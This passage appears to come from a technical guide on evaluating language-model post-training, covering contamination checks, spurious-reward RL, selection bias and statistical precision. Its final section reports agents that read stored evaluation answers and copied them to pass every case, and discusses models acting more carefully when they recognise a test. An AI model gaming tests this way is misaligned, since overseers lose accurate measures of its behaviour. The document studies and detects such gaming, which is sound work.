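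$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose the test prompt is "I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." The table shows which methods would find each of three possible training prompts.

| Training prompt | Exact match | Shared run of eight words | Embedding match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence in lower case | Found | Found | Found |
| "Help! I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I feel sick." | Missed | Found | Probably found |
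| "My talk is in the morning and my nerves are shot." | Missed | Missed | Probably found |

A policy that trained on the message about shot nerves has practised the test request, and neither exact nor n-gram matching would reveal it. Embedding matching could, but it would probably also flag "I have to give a presentation next month and can't wait", which calls for a different answer. It can also miss a test question copied into a long document, because the rest of the document has more influence on the vector. N-gram matching would find that copy, so it makes sense to use both. Someone also has to read a sample of the closest pairs to decide how similar is too similar.

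A close match between a training prompt and a test prompt is leakage when the training prompt came from the test prompt, for example when a language model wrote training data by paraphrasing a benchmark. But two users may also independently send messages with the same meaning, for example about panicking before a presentation. An in-distribution test set should include such messages as often as they really occur, and removing them all would turn it into a shifted test set.

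Reward models need the same search, covering responses as well as prompts. Public preference data can overlap with a reward-model benchmark because the original RewardBench and UltraFeedback both reused prompts from existing evaluations. Training on a benchmark's prompts alone gives a reward model a small advantage, but training on the same pairs of responses also reveals which response is correct.

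### Test problems in the pretraining data

Developers often can't search a model's pretraining data because the company that built the model has not released it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization instead by giving models the first part of a benchmark mathematics problem and checking whether they wrote the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly.

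| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% | Llama3.1-8B, given 80% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% | Llama3.1-8B, given 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 | 17.8 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model given 80% of a problem's text can sometimes guess the ending even if it has never seen the problem, so a completion rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. The two AIME rows provide one because the competition is held every year. Qwen completed 17 of the 30 problems from 2024 but only 5 from 2025, while Llama completed 4 and 3. Problems from the two years are similar in style, so Qwen most likely did worse on the 2025 problems because its training data contained the 2024 ones.

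Given only 60% of each problem's text, Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen correctly answered 2.0% and Llama 1.0%.

The completion test can reveal memorised problems, but a low completion rate doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. A model may have learned an answer from a paraphrase or a forum discussion without memorising the original wording. Dialogue prompts also rarely have one correct answer to memorise, though pretraining data may include a benchmark's rubrics or its highest-rated responses.

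### Gains under random rewards

Prior exposure can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it was. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The paper's first version also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the answer's format.

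Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the policy can't have learned mathematics from them. The same rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Much of the gain must therefore come from something Qwen had before training, and researchers have found evidence that format, reasoning habits and memory play a part.

Prompt format accounts for part of the gain. Qwen's base model scored much lower on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues put the questions in the official chat template, which the model had not been trained to use. In their replication, reinforcement learning mostly brought the model up to the score it already reached without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the group that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that one unusual prompt alone improved the model's MATH-500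 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Developers should therefore test the starting model with the format that suits it best before they attribute a gain to training.

Shao and colleagues also found that training reinforced Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to solve problems by writing code and working out the result without running it. With random or incorrect rewards, the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

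Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains mainly to memory. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation, so that no problem could have been in Qwen's training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with either five or ten steps and kept 300 for validation. Correct rewards improved the results steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made the model worse quickly.

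This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory caused the gain on MATH-500. RandomCalculation consists of long sums with decimal answers, and Wu and colleagues had to use a graded reward because the model almost never got an answer exactly right. The model was therefore much less sure of its answers than on MATH-500, where its confidence could have come from skill as well as memory. New competition problems that the model already solves confidently would be a better test.

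*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that spurious rewards can improve performance even without contamination. It treats its training data as clean because none of the datasets appears among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That list can't rule out copies of the same problems on ordinary web pages, so the disagreement about memorization remains unresolved.

### How random rewards can change a policy

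Both research groups trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. Random rewards raise and lower the probability of every response equally often, so without clipping they might be expected to have no effect on average. Clipping stops a good reward from pushing a token's probability above $(1+\epsilon)\pi_{\text{old}}$ and a bad one from pushing it below $(1-\epsilon)\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability before the update and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

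In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. If the probability rises above 0.6, only bad rewards still affect it, and they push it back down. If it falls below 0.4, only good rewards still affect it, and they push it back up, so the two effects balance.

With $\epsilon=0.2$, the clipping limits for a token with a probability of 0.85 are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit and clipping never pushes it down. It can still fall below 0.68, where clipping pushes it back up. The same is true of every token whose probability is above 0.83, though the lower limit varies with the probability. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely, which raises accuracy if those tokens were right.

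*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can teach. The researchers rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation, which made the probability of the rewarded behaviour easy to measure. They also fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce the quotation more often before reinforcement learning.

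| Model | Original model before → after RL | Fine-tuned copy before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

A policy can earn this reward only when it happens to write the quotation. If it samples eight responses at a time, a starting probability of 3.52% gives it a 25% chance of writing the quotation at least once per batch, compared with 2.5% for a starting probability of 0.31%. The largest original model learned nothing because it never wrote the quotation.

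Partial credit can overcome this limit. On one competition problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when training rewarded only the final answer, and to 92.2% when it also rewarded correct intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than reinforce existing answers, but a gain under an all-or-nothing reward depends heavily on what the starting model could already do.

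Clay and colleagues also repeated the random-reward experiment with two sets of prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on 100 mathematics problems, as it had for Shao and colleagues, but when trained on 10,000 varied messages from WildChat, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. The two sets differ in size as well as variety, so repetition of prompts may explain part of the difference. Still, dialogue developers usually train on broad sets of prompts, where such a misleading gain seems less likely.

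Training with random rewards on a narrow set of prompts can also damage a model. After 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts, a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model's score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only 2 or 3 points. Clay and colleagues suggest that training made the model more certain of answers it already favoured, but most of those answers were right at the start, so this doesn't easily explain the fall.

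Developers can check any held-out gain against a control run with random rewards, made by shuffling the rewards among the responses to each prompt and keeping everything else the same. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, so crediting the whole gain to correct rewards would have been misleading. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing a method on several model families, because a gain that appears only with Qwen may depend on Qwen's pretraining.

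### Choosing the best of many scores

Even without leakage, a test score is likely to be too high if developers used it to choose the checkpoint, for the same reason that a validation score is. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, each with a true win rate of 50%, and developers test them on 300 prompts. The standard error of each win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{300}}\approx 2.9\text{ points}.$$

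If the 20 errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest is about 1.87 standard errors above zero on average. The best checkpoint will therefore appear to win about 55.4% of comparisons:

$$1.87\times2.9\approx5.4\text{ points}.$$

In practice, developers test every checkpoint on the same prompts, which makes the inflation smaller. If the sample happens to contain many easy prompts, all 20 scores rise together, and this shared error doesn't help any checkpoint win. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the average inflation is about

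$$1.87\times2.9\times\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

It is 3.8 points with $\rho=0.5$ and 2.7 points with $\rho=0.75$. It is also smaller when one checkpoint really is much better than the others, because that checkpoint would score highest without luck.

If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good options, such as combinations of learning rate and dataset, and the errors are independent, the inflation grows to about 7.2 points. The peak of a gold-score curve is also the maximum of many noisy scores, so a developer who stops training there should score that checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting the result.

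Lumer, Sen and colleagues measured this kind of inflation in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026). Their agent searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. A language model read the agent's transcripts and rewrote its instructions, leaving its weights unchanged, and the program kept the version that scored best on 24 validation tasks. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and depended on whether the answer was correct and the citations supported it. The team then tested the winning version on 500 tasks, with no topic shared between training, validation and test.

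The best of six rewritten versions raised the validation score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On the 500 test tasks, the gain was 0.079. Reporting the validation gain would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to choosing instructions that scored well by chance on a small, noisy validation set. Memorisation seems an unlikely explanation. Nearly half of the winning instructions consisted of training questions with their answers, but the validation tasks covered different topics, so those answers could hardly have helped with them. Even on the 24 training questions, the new instructions raised the score by only 0.090.

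Their other runs support this explanation. They repeated the optimisation with two more random seeds, and the validation gain exceeded the test gain every time, by 0.034 to 0.160. Noise alone would sometimes make the validation gain smaller than the test gain, but choosing the highest validation score biases that score upwards.

In another experiment, the language model that rewrote the instructions received only a score, without written feedback on each part of the task. Averaged over two runs, the validation score rose by 0.040, but the score on 120 held-out tasks fell by 0.021. Two runs are too few to show that the new instructions did harm, but the validation score alone would have suggested an improvement.

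### A judge tuned on too few examples

Developers can overfit a judge in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated software quality on a five-point scale. Wahi tuned the model's instructions on 15 directories of code until 80% of its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings. With the same instructions, 51.9% of its ratings matched exactly on the full set of 54 directories.

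The full set appears to include the 15 directories used for tuning, which makes the drop look smaller than it was. If the judge matched 12 of those 15 ratings and 28 of all 54, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the size of the tuning set as ten, which would change this figure to 45%.)

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers rated the original 15 directories, but the reference ratings for the other 39 came from a language model tuned to the engineers' ratings. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between two language models. Engineers could rate a sample of the 39 to estimate how many.

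The 51.9% is also the best result from six rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, all tested on the same 54 directories. The first five rounds scored between 42.6% and 46.3%, a difference of two directories. The last round, which made the judge write its reasons before its score, matched five more directories than the fifth round but only three more than the first. The change may well have helped, but a gain of three to five directories is weaker evidence than the percentages make it seem.

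### Too few independent prompts

With a standard error of 2.9 points, a win rate on 300 prompts has a 95% interval that extends almost 6 points in each direction. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many prompts. Sampling more responses to each prompt helps less, because the prompts stay the same.

The problem is worse in small tests. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case could change the score by 12 to 25 points. In the largest test, with 100 cases, optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the one result strong enough to support a claim of generalisation. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case.

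Grouped turns also make a test less precise than the same number of independent prompts would. For example, 1,000 turns from 100 conversations of ten turns each have an effective sample size of only about 270 independent prompts if scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is then 3.0 points. Treating all 1,000 turns as independent would understate it as 1.6 points.

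Developers can avoid this mistake without knowing the correlation. They can average the scores within each conversation, calculate the standard deviation of the 100 averages, and divide it by $\sqrt{100}$. In this example the standard deviation would be about 30 points, which again gives a standard error of 3.0. If conversations differ in length, developers can use a bootstrap instead. They draw whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculate the overall win rate, and repeat this many times to see how much the win rate varies.

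The same issue affects Lumer and colleagues' result. Their 500 test tasks cover 254 topics, about two per topic, but their 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107 treats the tasks as independent. If the gains on two tasks with the same topic had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented value), the interval should be about 14% wider, but it would still exclude zero.

### Comparing policies on the same prompts

When two policies answer the same prompts, comparing their results prompt by prompt removes much of the noise. Suppose policy A beats a fixed reference response on 180 of 300 prompts and policy B beats it on 165, a difference of 5 percentage points. If developers treat the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.0 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

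Now suppose the policies had different results on only 45 prompts, with A winning 30 of them and B winning 15. The other 255 prompts don't favour either policy. The standard error of the paired difference is

$$\frac{1}{300}\sqrt{45-\frac{(30-15)^2}{300}}\approx2.2\text{ points}.$$

A difference of 5 points is now more than two standard errors, and the developers haven't collected any new data.

Lumer and colleagues compared the original and rewritten instructions on the same tasks. Calculated from their published figures, the standard error of the gain is about 0.014 with this pairing and would be 0.018 without it. They would have needed about 60% more tasks to reach the same precision with separate samples.

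Pairing doesn't account for differences between training runs, which can be large. Two of Lumer and colleagues' three runs differed only in random seed, but the gain was 0.079 in one (interval 0.051 to 0.107) and 0.130 in the other (interval 0.104 to 0.156), and the intervals hardly overlap.

The average gain over the three runs was 0.107. An interval based on the variation between them would run from about 0.04 to 0.17, much wider than the interval for any single run. The benefit is probably real, but three seeds are too few to measure its size precisely. Developers who can do only one or two full training runs could repeat the comparison with a smaller model to roughly estimate the variation, although a larger model may vary by a different amount.

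### Policies that recognise a test

A policy may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Benchmark prompts often differ in style from ordinary messages. They may be unusually tidy, refer to invented companies, or end with instructions about the answer's format. A policy trained on many such prompts could learn to respond more carefully to them than to ordinary messages. New prompts written in the same style wouldn't reveal this, because the policy would respond carefully to those too.

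Wahi reports an extreme case from 2026. Language model agents checking commercial contracts for violations could read a folder of results from earlier evaluations. The agents opened the files, found the expected answer for the current case, and copied it. One agent quoted the expected answer in its recorded reasoning and added, "We will output this exact string." The agents passed all 47 cases. After Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the pass rate with the same instructions fell to 68.1%.

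The 31.9-point difference measures the combined effect of recognising the test, having the answers available and having tools. Some of the drop may come from losing tools that the agents could have used legitimately. The result therefore doesn't indicate how much a chat model would change its behaviour if it merely suspected a test, but it shows that agents may use evidence of a test when it helps them score higher.

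The cheating was discovered because one case had a faulty reference answer, which required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest agent would do that, so a perfect score was a warning sign. Wahi now adds such "canary" cases on purpose. A dialogue test could include a rubric that requires the reply to the panicking presenter to mention a green umbrella. If a policy mentions one, the rubric has probably leaked. But a canary can detect only leaked answers. It would miss a policy that is simply more careful during tests, because that policy would have no reason to mention the umbrella.

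To look for that kind of change, developers can take real user messages and rewrite half of them in the style of a benchmark without changing the requests. They can then compare the policy's replies to each rewritten message and its original. The rewriting may also make a request clearer, so people should check that both versions ask for the same thing and are equally easy to understand. If the policy is still more careful with the benchmark-style versions, its test score overstates how careful it will be with users.
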